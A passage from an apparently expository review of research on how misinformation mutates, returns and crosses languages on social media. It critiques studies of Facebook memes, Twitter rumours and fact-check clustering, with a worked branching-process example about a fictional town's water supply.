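| "please post this as" | 2.59 | 23 |
| "proud to be a" | 1.79 | 20 |

All of these variants asked readers to repost them, so the comparison suggests that some ways of asking work better than others. Some phrases also spread from one meme to another. In 144 memes, at least one variant predicted that most readers "won't" repost it but that a worthy few "will". In 102 of those memes, the person who introduced this challenge had used it before in another meme or had a friend who had.

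These ratios probably overstate the effect of the words. In the Yule process older variants tend to be more popular, so a phrase that happened to be in an early version will seem to make posts more popular even if it has no effect. The evidence of selection is clearer for obvious errors, which people seem to have avoided copying. Variants that had accidentally picked up Facebook's own button text, such as "comment like unlike", were about a quarter as popular as the others.

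Sometimes two memes merged. In one case, someone pasted an anti-bullying message together with a message about a sick child, and others copied the combined text more than 10,000 times. If a false claim merged with a true one in this way, a single fact-check would no longer cover the whole post.

Edited versions also spread the meme to people with different political views. Adamic and colleagues placed users on a scale from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative), using the affiliations in their profiles. Those who posted the original health care message averaged −0.87, compared with 0.22 for a joke that no one should go without a beer and 0.96 for a version about people dying because "Obamacare" rations their care.

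Only about 7% of active US users had given an affiliation that the researchers could place on the scale, so these averages may not describe everyone who posted. Friends also tend to share political views, so a variant that starts among conservatives will mostly reach conservatives even if its wording gives it no advantage. Still, few liberals would probably have posted the "Obamacare" version even if they had seen it.

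People can also adapt false stories to their audiences. *Networks in a World Unknown* (2020), a study of public WhatsApp groups in the Venezuelan refugee crisis, describes false advice about the coronavirus that usually cited an invented doctor. The doctor's nationality changed to suit the group receiving the message. Unlike most of the small edits on Facebook, these changes must have been deliberate, but the study gives no evidence on whether the adapted versions spread further.

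A higher mutation rate did not make a meme more successful, as the correlation between mutation rate and total number of copies was below 0.1. Popular variants kept mutating at the same rate as rare ones, so memes did not settle on a best version. Mutation may matter more for how long a false claim lasts. In *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media*, Cheng, Quelle and Hale (2026) found that conspiracy claims whose wording changed early survived longer.

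### Does a comment help misinformation spread?

Yan, Lin and Chung (2022), in *Are Mutated Misinformation More Contagious?*, tested whether changed misinformation spreads more. By mutation they mean the text that users add when they share a news article, and the article itself stays the same. They collected 238,936 tweets about COVID-19 with links to 78 news sites, from January to May 2020, and sorted them into three levels of originality:

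- a bare link or the article's own title (63%)
- the title plus a comment (15%)
- mostly the user's own words (22%)

Tweets linking to the least credible sites were more likely to contain only the link or title (76%) than tweets linking to the most credible sites (60%). The researchers then tested whether a tweet's originality predicted its popularity, controlling for follower count, topic, emotional words, hashtags and mentions.

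They report that mutated information spread 1.28 times more, but they measured only whether a tweet received at least one like or retweet, which about half of the tweets did. The figure appears to be an odds ratio for an increase of one standard deviation in originality, a little less than one step on the three-level scale. An increase of that size would raise a tweet's chance of getting any reaction from 50% to about 56%. The result doesn't show whether comments help a tweet reach thousands of people, and it counts likes as spread even though liking a tweet doesn't reshare it.

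Yan and colleagues also conclude that the effect is stronger for misinformation. Their two analyses disagree about this.

| Credibility of the linked site | Effect in the regression | Effect in the causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable journalism | 0.214 | 0.055 |
| Low-quality journalism | 0.295 | No valid estimate |
| Negligent or deceptive | 0.206 | 0.184 |
| Little regard for the truth | 0.174 | 0.080 |

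In the regression, originality had its smallest effect for the two least credible groups. The conclusion that misinformation benefits most therefore depends on the causal model, which is meant to account for causes the researchers could not observe, and which failed for one of the two credible groups. The evidence for this conclusion is weak, though the evidence that comments are associated with more reactions is fairly good.

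Selection could also explain part of the main result. People who write comments may have more attentive followers, and they may comment on stories that would have done well anyway. Follower count is a poor control for either. The researchers downloaded the tweets after the event, so the data lack tweets that users or Twitter had deleted. The data also leave out false claims without a link to a news site.

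Some users contradicted the article they shared. One wrote "Not true" and explained that they had just bought masks at a local shop. The language model scored how far each comment departed from the article and gave this one 0.95 out of 1. The study therefore treats it as highly mutated misinformation, although retweeting it would spread a correction.

A better design would compare posts in which the same person shares the same link in different words. Tan, Lee and Pang (2014), in *The effect of wording on message propagation*, collected many such pairs of tweets and tested whether people and a program could pick the one with more retweets. People did better than chance but were far from perfect, and the program did better than the average person. Wording therefore seems to have some effect on how far a post spreads, but the pairs were not specifically about misinformation.

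Quote tweets, in which a user adds a comment to someone else's post, raise the same problem. *Digital cloning of online social networks for language-sensitive agent-based modeling of misinformation* (2024) reports that quote tweets drew about 50% more impressions than plain retweets in its data. Part of that gap may come from who writes quote tweets and which posts they quote.

### Rumours and their parodies

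*Rumor Cascades* (Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues, 2014), the Facebook study that found more shares for true rumours than for false ones, also followed edited versions of two rumours over time. The first is a chain message called "money bags", which says that a month with five Fridays, five Saturdays and five Sundays comes once every 823 years and promises money to people who pass it on. In fact there is about one such month a year.

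Users kept updating the month, which anyone could check against a calendar. A version about October, correct for 2010, returned in January 2011, when it was out of date. A version about July, correct for 2011, then took over. Every version kept the false claim of "823 years".

By 2013 users were sharing the message as a photo, which they could not easily edit. A photo naming July received more than 1.1 million shares that summer, although the qualifying month was March. Friggeri and colleagues suggest that this could result from the new format or be a coincidence. If the format was responsible, a share button may reduce both harmful edits and useful corrections.

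The second rumour, which began circulating in English in July 2011, said that Facebook would start charging its users unless they copied a message. Three kinds of text followed:

| Text | Approximate number of posts |
|---|---|
| The rumour | 12.7 million |
| The three most popular parodies | 8.6 million |
| Messages explaining that it was a hoax | 5,000 |

The leading parody told users to stand naked on the dining table and dance the Macarena. It was already circulating during the rumour's first peak, but became dominant only in a second burst. Friggeri and colleagues conclude that humour countered the rumour better than the truth did. However, their data do not show that the parody stopped anyone from posting the rumour. The parody also partly depended on the rumour, because people needed to know the original to get the joke. Of those who posted the leading parody, 65% had a friend who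 had posted the original.

A detector that grouped these texts by shared wording and flagged them all as misinformation would wrongly flag the parodies, which make up 8.6 million of the 21.3 million posts, or 40%.

The study's main sample favours large cascades because it includes a photo only if someone posted a link to the fact-checking site Snopes in the comments on the photo or one of its shares. If each post in a cascade attracts such a link with probability p, a cascade of n posts enters the sample with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The researchers estimate that p is about 0.35% for false rumours, which gives a cascade of 10 posts a 3% chance of inclusion and one of 1,000 posts a 97% chance.

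The histories of the two rumours come from the older copy-and-paste data, so the Snopes links did not determine which versions appear. But the researchers picked these rumours as examples, and both were extremely popular. Rumours whose edited versions all failed would make less interesting examples, and there may be many more of them.

### When one variant is more infectious

A rare edit can extend a story's reach by making it more infectious, while edits that leave infectiousness unchanged have no effect on reach. Alexander and Day (2010), in *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, modelled the same effect in a disease that spreads poorly among people until it mutates. They extended the branching process to give each strain its own reproduction number, R, and Eletreby and colleagues applied the same model to information.

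Suppose the first version of the Easterby story is "An engineer switched off a chlorine pump on Tuesday", with R = 0.8. One in ten people who pass it on change it to "The council switched off our chlorine to save money", with R = 1.3, and nobody changes it back. Without mutation, the first version would always die out.

Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that a story dies out if it starts from one post of the first or the second version. A story dies out only if every branch that grows from the post dies out. If the number of reshares follows a Poisson distribution, as in the earlier examples, this gives

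q₂ = e^(1.3(q₂ − 1))

q₁ = e^(0.8(0.9q₁ + 0.1q₂ − 1))

Solving the first equation gives q₂ = 0.577, so a post of the second version has a 42% chance of starting a cascade that keeps growing. Putting that value into the second equation gives q₁ = 0.899, so the engineer story, which should die out, starts such a cascade about 10% of the time.

A rough check gives nearly the same answer. Each post of the first version leads to an average of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 further posts of that version, so a story gets about 1/(1 − 0.72) ≈ 3.6 such posts on average. Each also leads to an average of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 posts of the second version, or 0.29 in total. Multiplying 0.29 by the 42% chance gives 12%, which is slightly too high because it counts a story twice if two of its mutations succeed.

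| R of the first version | Probability of mutation | Chance that the story takes off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 1.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 10.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 15.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.7% |

The last row shows why a story's original infectiousness still matters. A version that people reshare more often has more chances to mutate before it disappears. A monitoring system that tracked only the first wording would detect a few posts and then none, and might stop tracking the story just as the second wording was starting to spread.

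More mutation does not always help a story spread, as Alexander and Day also found for diseases. If people turned 40% of the reshares of the council version back into the engineer version, each post of the council version would produce only 1.3 × 0.6 = 0.78 exact copies. The story would then always die out, even allowing for copies that mutated a second time. Since edits can help, harm or do nothing, it is not surprising that the mutation rate did not predict the total spread of the Facebook memes.

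Eletreby and colleagues found that a model with a single variant could predict whether a large outbreak was possible and how big it would be, but was inaccurate about how likely one was. The Easterby example shows how this can happen. Most posts in a successful cascade would repeat the council version, so a researcher who fitted one R to them would get about 1.3. That value implies a 42% chance of taking off, about four times the true chance for a story that starts as the engineer version.

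The results of other simulations of mutation depend heavily on their designers' assumptions. In *Development of a Mutable Meme Model*, by Lewis, Mattson and colleagues, simple distorted messages replaced the original, but the researchers had made simulated people less likely to adopt complicated messages. *Digital cloning of online social networks for language-sensitive agent-based modeling of misinformation* found that adding mutation changed the share of users who took up misinformation by less than 1%, partly because the mutation model covered few users.

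The values 0.8 and 1.3 are also invented. To estimate them for a real false story, researchers would have to trace each edited post to its parent, as Adamic and colleagues did, and count the reshares per post for each version. They would also need to include versions that hardly anyone shared, because counting only the successful ones would make editing look more useful than it is.

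## How claims persist, return and cross languages

Facebook users kept the "money bags" message in circulation for years by changing the month it named. Other false stories come back long after they first spread. Poynter (2018), a journalism institute that runs a fact-checking network, traced a hoax about voting machines and the investor George Soros. It spread a month before the 2016 US election and resembled a 2012 hoax. In late October 2018 it drew tens of thousands of likes and shares as a Facebook meme, although several of Facebook's fact-checking partners had already debunked it.

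A story can also return unchanged. In November 2018, while Florida was recounting votes, Donald Trump Jr. shared a 2012 article about possible non-citizens on the state's voter rolls without mentioning its date. According to Snopes, old articles about those rolls went viral twice during the recount. A text search would easily find such an article, but it misled readers because it was old, and comparing wording does not take age into account.

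### Which stories come back

Shin and colleagues (2018) followed 17 political rumours on Twitter for 13 months around the 2012 US presidential election. Eleven of the 13 false rumours came back repeatedly, and none of the four true ones did. False rumours averaged 3.31 separate peaks of activity, compared with one for true rumours. According to Saraswati's summary of the study, *The diffusion of misinformation on social media* (2019), the rumours surged around Election Day and then stopped.

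If truth were unrelated to whether a rumour returned, the chance that all four true rumours would be among the six that did not return would be 15 in 2,380, or 0.6%, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. But most of the rumours concerned Barack Obama or Mitt Romney, and a campaign gives people a reason to revive old accusations until the vote. The result may reflect that election more than false stories in general.

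Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025), in *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter reveals graded effects of ambiguity*, repeated the comparison with 123 stories and about 1.9 million tweets. They took the verdicts from Snopes and PolitiFact, another American fact-checking organisation. They also tested a rival explanation, that stories return because their truth is unclear, and counted a story as ambiguous if its verdict was "mostly false", "mixed" or "mostly true".

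A day counted as a peak if it had more tweets than any other day within a week of it and at least 10% as many as the story's busiest day. If the story about Easterby's chlorine drew 1,000 tweets on its busiest day, a new wave in November that peaked at 90 tweets a day would not count as a return, but one that peaked at 110 would. This rule makes returns harder to detect for stories with a very large first day. In Shin and colleagues' data, true rumours had about half of their tweets on the busiest day and false ones had less than a fifth, so the rule may have hidden some returns of true rumours.

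Kauk and colleagues removed tweets that expressed doubt, linked to the fact-checkers or contradicted the story, which made up about a third of those collected. Without this step, a wave of corrections could have looked like the story returning. Of the 123 stories, 60 had only one peak, and the story with the most had 31.

They then compared four models of the number of peaks using the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Both combine a measure of how well the model fits the data with a penalty for each extra term, and the penalty is heavier in BIC. Lower scores are better.

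| What the number of peaks depends on | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the verdict | 457.19 | 462.81 |
| Falsehood | 458.14 | 466.58 |
| Ambiguity | 454.37 | 462.80 |
| Falsehood and ambiguity | 451.95 | 463.19 |

The relative likelihood of two models is e raised to half the difference between their AIC scores. For the ambiguity model against the falsehood model, it is e^((458.14 − 454.37)/2), or about 6.6, which favours the ambiguity model. The model with both effects does best, and its curve peaks between "mixed" and "mostly false".

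The evidence for either effect is weaker than the 6.6 suggests. The ambiguity model ties on BIC with the model that ignores the verdict. The best model explains about 2% of the variation in the number of peaks and about 6% in how concentrated the tweets were on one day. Only nine of the 123 stories had the verdict "mixed". Still, the ambiguity effect held up when Kauk and colleagues changed the peak rule, the minimum number of tweets and the similarity threshold. The falsehood effect often did not, and it disappeared when they accounted for features such as negative wording and follower counts.

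Ambiguous stories may return because people keep looking for an answer. This would fit with what Zubiaga and colleagues found, that users tend to support a rumour until someone resolves it. But the verdicts record how fact-checkers judged a story, and readers may have felt no doubt. Partly true stories may also return because they are harder to refute. For example, the Easterby plant could not simply deny that it had switched off a chlorine pump.

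The collection method could have hidden some returns of false stories. Kauk and colleagues downloaded the tweets after the event and cite a study in which more than 30% of tweets had disappeared after four years. If Twitter deleted false tweets more often than true ones, false stories returned more often than these data show.

Repeated waves also occur outside Twitter. Liang, Wei and Chen (2023) found that falsehoods about COVID-19 on the Chinese platform Weibo began with a burst and then had several further peaks. They studied only misinformation, so their data cannot show whether true stories follow the same pattern.

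The tone of a story can change while its content stays much the same. *Large-scale analysis of online social data* (Kauk, Humprecht and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million tweets on 366 fact-checked stories. Tweets about false stories grew more negative over time, unlike tweets about true stories. However, it found no evidence that the main narratives of false and true stories evolved differently.

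### Following one claim through many posts

To find out whether a claim has returned, researchers must decide which posts make it. In the study of 123 stories, a tweet counted if its embedding had a similarity of at least 0.7 to the fact-checker's wording. This works only after someone has written the claim down, and it loses posts that have moved far from that wording. A common alternative needs no reference text:

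1. Turn every post into an embedding.
2. Link two posts if their similarity exceeds a threshold.
3. Treat each group of posts that links connect, directly or through other posts, as one claim.

Cheng and colleagues used this method on 446,829 posts, which form about 100 billion pairs. To avoid comparing every pair, their program looked up roughly the ten nearest neighbours of each post. It doubled that number until the farthest neighbour fell below their threshold of 0.88.

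The method can follow a claim through gradual rewording, but it can also join posts that have little in common. A similarity of 0.88 corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees between two embeddings. If post B lies 28 degrees from A, and C lies another 28 degrees away in the same direction, then A and C are 57 degrees apart. Their similarity is

2 × 0.88² − 1 = 0.55

This is the lowest possible value. If the change from B to C is unrelated to the change from A to B, the similarity of A and C will be about 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.77.

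| Links between two posts | Lowest possible similarity | Similarity if the changes are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

For example, "They turned the chlorine off in Easterby" could link to "They turned the chlorine off in Easterby and now children are ill", which could link to "Children in Easterby are ill". The plant's records would show whether the first post is true but not whether the last one is, so the group contains two claims.

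Something like this may have happened in Cheng and colleagues' data. They quote two posts that supposedly make the same claim about child trafficking. One accuses the national media of pretending that trafficking does not exist, and the other accuses the Democratic Party of using it as a cover. A single fact-check probably would not settle both.

Checks by hand suggest that such errors are uncommon when groups are small. Quelle and colleagues grouped fact-checks using a threshold of 0.875, then asked coders to compare the two least similar texts in each of 100 groups. The two texts made different claims in seven groups. But groups with more than one member averaged only 2.52 fact-checks, which leaves little room for long chains. Much longer chains can form among thousands of posts about one claim, and Cheng and colleagues checked only 20 pairs at each threshold.

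The threshold also affects how common repeated claims seem to be. In Quelle and colleagues' data, about 32% of fact-checks matched at least one other at a threshold of 0.80, compared with 12% at 0.875 and 7% at 0.90.

Both studies found that claims drift. Among fact-checks in the same group but not directly linked, Quelle and colleagues found that average similarity fell from 0.80 to 0.73 as the time between them grew to a year. In Cheng and colleagues' posts, most of the fall came within the first 30 days. Part of the fall may come from which claims remain in the comparison, because two texts can be a year apart only if their claim lasted a year, and long-lived claims probably have larger and more varied groups. Following the same claims from start to finish would avoid this problem. The studies also share authors and a method, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between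 separate teams would be.

### Whether claims that change last longer

Cheng and colleagues studied whether drift helps a conspiracy claim survive. They searched 2.77 billion tweets about COVID-19, in English and other languages, posted from January 2020 to November 2022. The search used 37 patterns based on keywords from fact-checks, and they then used a language model to remove irrelevant posts.

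The keywords for this collection came from fact-checks dated February to June 2020, so a variant that no longer used any of them would disappear from the data even if people kept sharing it. The language model also judged only whether a post related to a conspiracy theory, not whether its writer believed it, so a theory could survive in the data partly because people were mocking it.

A claim counted as finished after 30 days without a post. About 79% of claims did not last beyond the first day, and the main analysis left them out.

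The researchers used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to compare how long patients live. It estimates the proportion of claims remaining after each day by multiplying the daily survival rates up to that point. If 20 of 100 claims end on the first day and 8 of the remaining 80 end on the second, the estimate is 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%.

To compare groups of claims, Cheng and colleagues fitted a model in which the share still alive after t days is

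S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^ρ)

λ sets how long claims typically last, and ρ determines how a claim's risk of ending changes with age. The estimated ρ is about 0.7, and a value below 1 means that the longer a claim has lasted, the less likely it is to end soon. A time ratio multiplies λ, so a ratio of 1.27 lengthens every lifespan by 27%. If a fifth of the claims in one group last at least 10 days, a fifth of those in the other last at least 12.7 days.

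Cheng and colleagues measured each claim's drift as the average distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between its first post and its other posts from the first 24 hours. Claims with above-median drift had a time ratio of 1.27 compared with claims that had none. Claims with less drift had no advantage, with a ratio of 0.99.

The paper describes the time ratio of 1.27 as a 27% higher likelihood of persisting, but it means that drifting claims last 27% longer. The effect on the probability of persisting depends on the day. With ρ = 0.7, the share of drifting claims persisting to a given day is the share of other claims persisting to that day, raised to the power 0.846 (1.27^(−0.7)).

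| Claims without drift still alive on a given day | Drifting claims still alive on the same day |
|---|---|
| 50% | 56% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 5% | 8% |

The median distance of only 0.006 does not support Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that small changes of wording are enough to prolong a claim. The group that lasted longer was made up of every claim above the median, and some of those may have changed a great deal. The claims below the median, which changed little, did not last longer.

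The comparison group is also unusual because it combines claims with only one post on their first day, which have no drift by definition, with claims that people copied word for word. The model controls for the number of early posts, which should remove part of this problem. It also controls for likes, retweets, the number of users and their followers, but not for topic or events in the news. A rumour about vaccines may attract many wordings on its first day because many people care about vaccines, and it may last for the same reason. Rewording would then be a sign of the interest that keeps the claim going.

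The result holds when Cheng and colleagues measure drift in the first hour instead of the first day, with a ratio of 1.28 (95% confidence interval about 1.09 to 1.48). But given two claims, the model correctly predicts which will last longer only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the same model, claims whose early posts had more retweets or came from accounts with more followers ended slightly sooner, so early popularity is a poor guide to which claims will persist.

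### Changes measured over a whole lifetime

Cheng and colleagues report much larger ratios for other kinds of change. They counted each post's words in categories such as health or risk, and looked for large shifts between consecutive posts. They also used a language model to extract who was acting, what they did and to whom, and recorded when the type of actor, action or target changed.

| Type of change | Time ratio |
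|---|---|
| Words about time | 1.30 |
| Words about health | 1.30 |
| Words about risk | 1.43 |
| Words about thinking and reasoning | 1.67 |
| Words about family, friends and other social relations | 2.22 |
| Actor | 2.92 (1.46 with the other two in the model) |
| Action | 2.89 (1.68) |
| Target | 2.86 (1.39) |

The ratio for social words is based on only 38 claims that changed in this way. The ratios for actor, action and target shrink by almost half or more when the model includes all three, because the changes usually occur together. Cheng and colleagues say they cannot determine which change matters most.

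A more basic problem with these ratios is that the researchers looked for changes over a claim's whole life, and a claim that lasts longer has more time to change. Suppose that half of all claims last 5 days and half last 50, that each claim has a 5% chance of changing on any day, and that changes have no effect on survival. Then 23% of the short-lived claims and 92% of the long-lived ones will change at some point. The changed claims will last 41 days on average and the unchanged ones 9 days. That is a ratio of 4.5, larger than any in the table, even though changing did not make any claim last longer.

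The 24-hour analysis avoids this problem because it measures drift first and then compares how much longer the claims last. To also use later changes, a model could treat each claim as unchanged until the day it first changes, and compare it only with claims that had reached the same age. Until someone does this, the best estimate of the benefit of changing is 1.27, though this may reflect topic or news events.

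The method of grouping posts could make changes to a claim seem more or less helpful to its survival than they are. If the links wrongly join two claims, the group will show a change of actor or action and will also last longer, because it covers the time both claims circulated. If a claim changes so much that the links break, the old claim will seem to end and a new one to begin, which makes heavy rewriting look less effective at keeping a claim in circulation than it is.

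Cheng and colleagues use stories that the coronavirus came from a laboratory to illustrate how a story's target can change. Early versions named the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and later ones named a laboratory in Winnipeg and the American military base at Fort Detrick. These are separate claims, because evidence about one laboratory would not settle an accusation against another, but they belong to the same kind of story. Studying how long the story lasts would require following it across claims, which this study does not attempt.

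The researchers also read samples of claims that had lasted more than a week. They found two main patterns, which match those in the retelling experiments. The first was simplification, in which users reduced an argument to a label such as "hoax", added a call to wake up or vote, or dropped the words that showed reasoning. In the second, assimilation, users changed claims to fit their own views. In one claim, a post about "people who proclaim" something was followed by one that called it the "biggest hoax in history" and mentioned a plan to reduce the world's population. Other changes made the victims more sympathetic, such as calling young people "children".

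These examples help explain what the numbers measure, but they cannot show that simplifying or assimilating a claim prolongs it, because the researchers sampled only long-lasting claims and had no short-lived ones for comparison. They also note that they compared pairs of posts from two moments, and that the changes do not necessarily run in one direction.

They recommend that fact-checkers focus on the simple core assertion of a conspiracy theory, because the details are likely to change. For Easterby, that would mean keeping the answer to "Did the plant stop chlorinating the water?" easy to find, even as the council's alleged motive changes.

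### How often claims cross languages

Researchers can use fact-checks to follow claims across languages without data from every platform. *Lost in translation* (2025), the journal version of Quelle and colleagues' study, grouped 264,487 fact-checks in 95 languages. It reports that 10.26% of claims, more than 27,000, were fact-checked more than once, and that 32.26% of these crossed into another language.

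The 10.26% appears to be a share of fact-checks, since 10.26% of 264,487 is about 27,100. In the 2023 version, a repeated claim had 2.52 fact-checks on average. If that still holds, these fact-checks cover about 11,000 distinct claims, or roughly 4% of all distinct claims in the data. Either way, most claims appear only once in the collection. They may still have spread more widely, because a claim can spread through a country where nobody checks it.

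The number of fact-checkers in each language also affects the 32.26%. Claims in English have many chances to receive a second English fact-check, since almost half of the organisations that Quelle and colleagues counted worked in English. In a language with only one organisation, a repeated claim will usually look as if it has crossed languages. To allow for this, the 2023 version compared the groups with ones in which each fact-check's language was drawn at random from the overall mix. The real groups contained far fewer languages, which is good evidence that claims tend to stay within a language.

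Quelle and colleagues also found that 80.7% of the claims that crossed languages stayed within one language family, as classified by Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages. English, Spanish and Hindi are all Indo-European, so a claim that moved from Spanish to Hindi could count as staying within one family. The figure is therefore weak evidence that claims move mostly between neighbouring or closely related languages.

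Claims cross languages more often in other collections. *MultiClaimNet* (2025) combines three sets of grouped fact-checks in 86 languages. Half of the groups in the largest set contain more than one language, and the proportion is higher in the two smaller sets. The multilingual groups average between 2.4 and 3.8 languages, depending on the set. Researchers assembled all of these collections from fact-checks, so the percentages are not estimates for misinformation in general.

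### Routes between languages

People who read more than one language can spread a claim into a second language before it is popular in the first. Lai, Toriumi and Yoshida (2023), in *A cross-lingual analysis on the spread of misinformation*, studied false claims on Twitter that the drug ivermectin is an effective treatment for COVID-19. Japanese users often found and widely shared English posts before English-speaking users did, although the researchers had expected them to pick up claims that were already popular in English. A monitoring team that waits for a claim to become popular in its original language could therefore miss the start of its spread in another.

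Governments also push claims into several languages. *A multilingual analysis of pro Russian misinformation on Twitter* cites research that traced a story about biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine to a campaign by Russia's defence ministry and state media. That research found related posts in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The Twitter study found that the story was also surprisingly popular in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, in Korean. It did not investigate who was behind the posts, so it cannot show how much of this came from the campaign rather than ordinary users.

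Private messaging is harder to observe. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) examined messages in three languages that people sent to fact-checkers from March to May 2021. Some users sent claims in more than one language, but no user whose claims were checked had written to more than one organisation. Each organisation therefore saw only part of what such users received, and would need to share its tips with others to notice that a claim had crossed languages.

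### What changes in a crossing, and how long checking takes

*Lost in translation* reports that claims change more when they cross languages. In the 2023 version, Quelle and colleagues took the two least similar fact-checks of each repeated claim and counted the steps on the shortest path of links between them. Each extra step lowered the pair's similarity by about 0.06, roughly 30 times the 0.002 drop for each extra language. Both effects are statistically significant.

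This comparison may understate the effect of translation. Two very different texts need more steps to connect them, so if crossing a language changes a claim a lot, part of that change will show up as a longer path. On the other hand, an embedding model gives a text and its translation slightly different numbers, so even a perfect translation would look slightly changed. This could explain a figure as small as 0.002. The texts are fact-checkers' summaries of claims, so some of the measured change may come from how editors in different countries write. A detector trained on these summaries would not have seen the wording of the original posts.

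A claim can also become less distorted as it moves into other languages. *Risk Communication and Infodemic Misframing in Legionella spp. Environmental Surveillance* examined 95 news items about tests for *Legionella*, the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, in Greek hotels. Many reported that 50% of hotels had tested positive without explaining that the tests had targeted hotels linked to cases. Of the Greek items, 84% distorted the figure, compared with 42% of the 12 German items and 18% of the 22 British ones. The sample is small and consists of news reports, which editors revise, so it is weak evidence about WhatsApp messages.

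Fact-checkers also take longer to check claims that have crossed a language barrier, according to *Lost in translation*. In the 2023 data, 56% of linked fact-checks appeared within a week of each other and 68% within three weeks. In the remaining third or so, the earlier verdict had been available for at least three weeks when the later one appeared. A fact-checker in Warsaw who could find a Spanish verdict on the same claim might save much of the work, though she would still have to check whether the Polish version named a different hospital, law or official.

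## How true facts and separate claims are joined into a misleading narrative

A verdict from another country helps a fact-checker only if the story contains a false claim to check. A story can also mislead without a false claim, and in Easterby this could happen in at least four ways.

| Method | What a post contains, all of it real | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Two water samples that failed tests this year | 398 samples that passed |
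| Missing context | The council cut water spending by £2 million | It finished building a reservoir last year |
| False causal link | A pump went off on Tuesday and six children had stomach upsets on Wednesday | The hospital sees about six such children on most days |
| Old or mislabelled image | A photo of brown tap water | It shows another town in 2019 |

The most popular story on Facebook in the run-up to the 2020 US election lacked context, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024). The story reported that someone had found military ballots in the trash, most of them votes for Donald Trump. That was true, but the headline did not mention that there were nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

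Statistics can mislead in the same way. In November 2022 a Washington Post headline, which the newspaper later changed, said that vaccinated people made up a majority of COVID deaths. Suppose that 8,000 of 10,000 people are vaccinated, that 10 in every 10,000 unvaccinated people die, and that vaccination cuts this risk by 70%. On average, 2 of the 2,000 unvaccinated people and 2.4 of the 8,000 vaccinated people then die, so vaccinated people account for 55% of the deaths even though the vaccine works well.

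Sites known for misleading stories also rely on real reporting. *Junk News & Information Sharing During the 2019 UK General Election* (2020) examined the 22 most popular junk news stories on British Facebook pages over three weeks. Nearly all of them distorted or exaggerated reports from established outlets, and few invented their facts.

### Accurate headlines that support false stories

Goel, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, tested whether people who share fake news also pick out mainstream articles that fit the same stories. They worked in four steps:

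1. They took about 420,000 news articles that members of a panel of 1.6 million US voters had shared on Twitter between May 2018 and November 2021. At least 20 people had shared each one.
2. They used ratings from NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites, to identify outlets that regularly publish false content.
3. For each pair of a fake news article and a reliable one, they counted the users who had shared both, and scored the pair by how far that number exceeded what the popularity of the two articles would predict. Mainstream articles in the top 1% counted as "co-shared". Articles from the same outlets that fell outside the top 5% served as a comparison group.
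4. A program reduced each text to short strings that record who does what to whom, such as "vaccine cause shingles". The researchers compared these with a library of more than 27,000 strings from false fact-checked claims and from fake news, where they kept only strings that recurred.

The average co-shared article contained 0.94 strings from the library, compared with 0.58 for the comparison articles. Goel and colleagues treat the 0.58 as noise, because ordinary reports use some of the same language. If so, about three-fifths of the matches in the co-shared articles would have occurred anyway. After the researchers allowed for the politics of each article's audience, the odds of containing such a string were still 1.24 times as high for co-shared articles. The difference also held in 16 of 18 tests after they removed direct quotations.

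However, the comparison articles did not have to cover the same topics. Someone who shares false stories about vaccines probably also shares more ordinary news about vaccines, and an article about vaccines is more likely to match a string about them. The two case studies partly reduce this problem because they compare articles on one subject. Among users who had shared fake news about voter fraud, the most shared of the Washington Post's 99 articles on voter fraud or postal voting was an August 2020 history piece headlined "Mail-in ballots were part of a plot to deny Lincoln reelection in 1864".

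The researchers found 11 co-shared articles from liberal outlets that could support the story of widespread fraud in 2020:

- Three had content that users could cite directly, including the Lincoln piece and a 2012 New York Times report on faulty postal ballots.
- Six reported real cases or well-founded allegations, such as a West Virginia mail carrier who pleaded guilty to attempted election fraud.
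- Two quoted false claims without correcting them.

One user shared the mail carrier's case with the comment "But but but this would never really happen!!!" The error is to infer from this one case that fraud occurred on a scale that could change the result. A fact-check of the article would not address that inference.

In the other case study, the researchers read nine articles that contained strings about vaccinated people spreading disease. Three had misleading headlines, and two were old reports that users linked to the COVID-19 vaccines, including a 2015 story about a vaccine for chickens. The other four had no obvious misleading use, so a matching string does not reliably indicate a misleading story.

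Goel and colleagues conclude that users strategically repurpose mainstream news. Pranav Goel told Maryland Today, the University of Maryland's news site, that the headlines became "ammunition" for people pushing anti-vaccine stories. Co-sharing alone does not prove intent, since people may simply share whatever agrees with their views. They were probably not mocking the articles, though. Three annotators read 100 tweets in which repeat sharers of fake news linked to trustworthy outlets, and a majority found criticism of the article or outlet in only three.

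The co-shared articles also reached more people. On average about 121 panel members shared each one, compared with 58 for each fake news article.

### How reach produces the figure of 46

In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimate that unflagged vaccine content affected people's intention to get vaccinated 46 times as much as flagged content did, mostly because more people saw it.

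VaccineNation's *study investigates facebook vaccine misinformation* describes how researchers measured the effect of a single post. In the first experiment, 8,603 Americans saw either a neutral post or one of 40 items that fact-checkers had debunked. Seeing one false item lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points on average. In the second, 10,122 people saw articles from a set of 90 that Facebook users had shared widely. The only feature that consistently predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful. Once the researchers accounted for this, it made no significant difference whether the headline was false.

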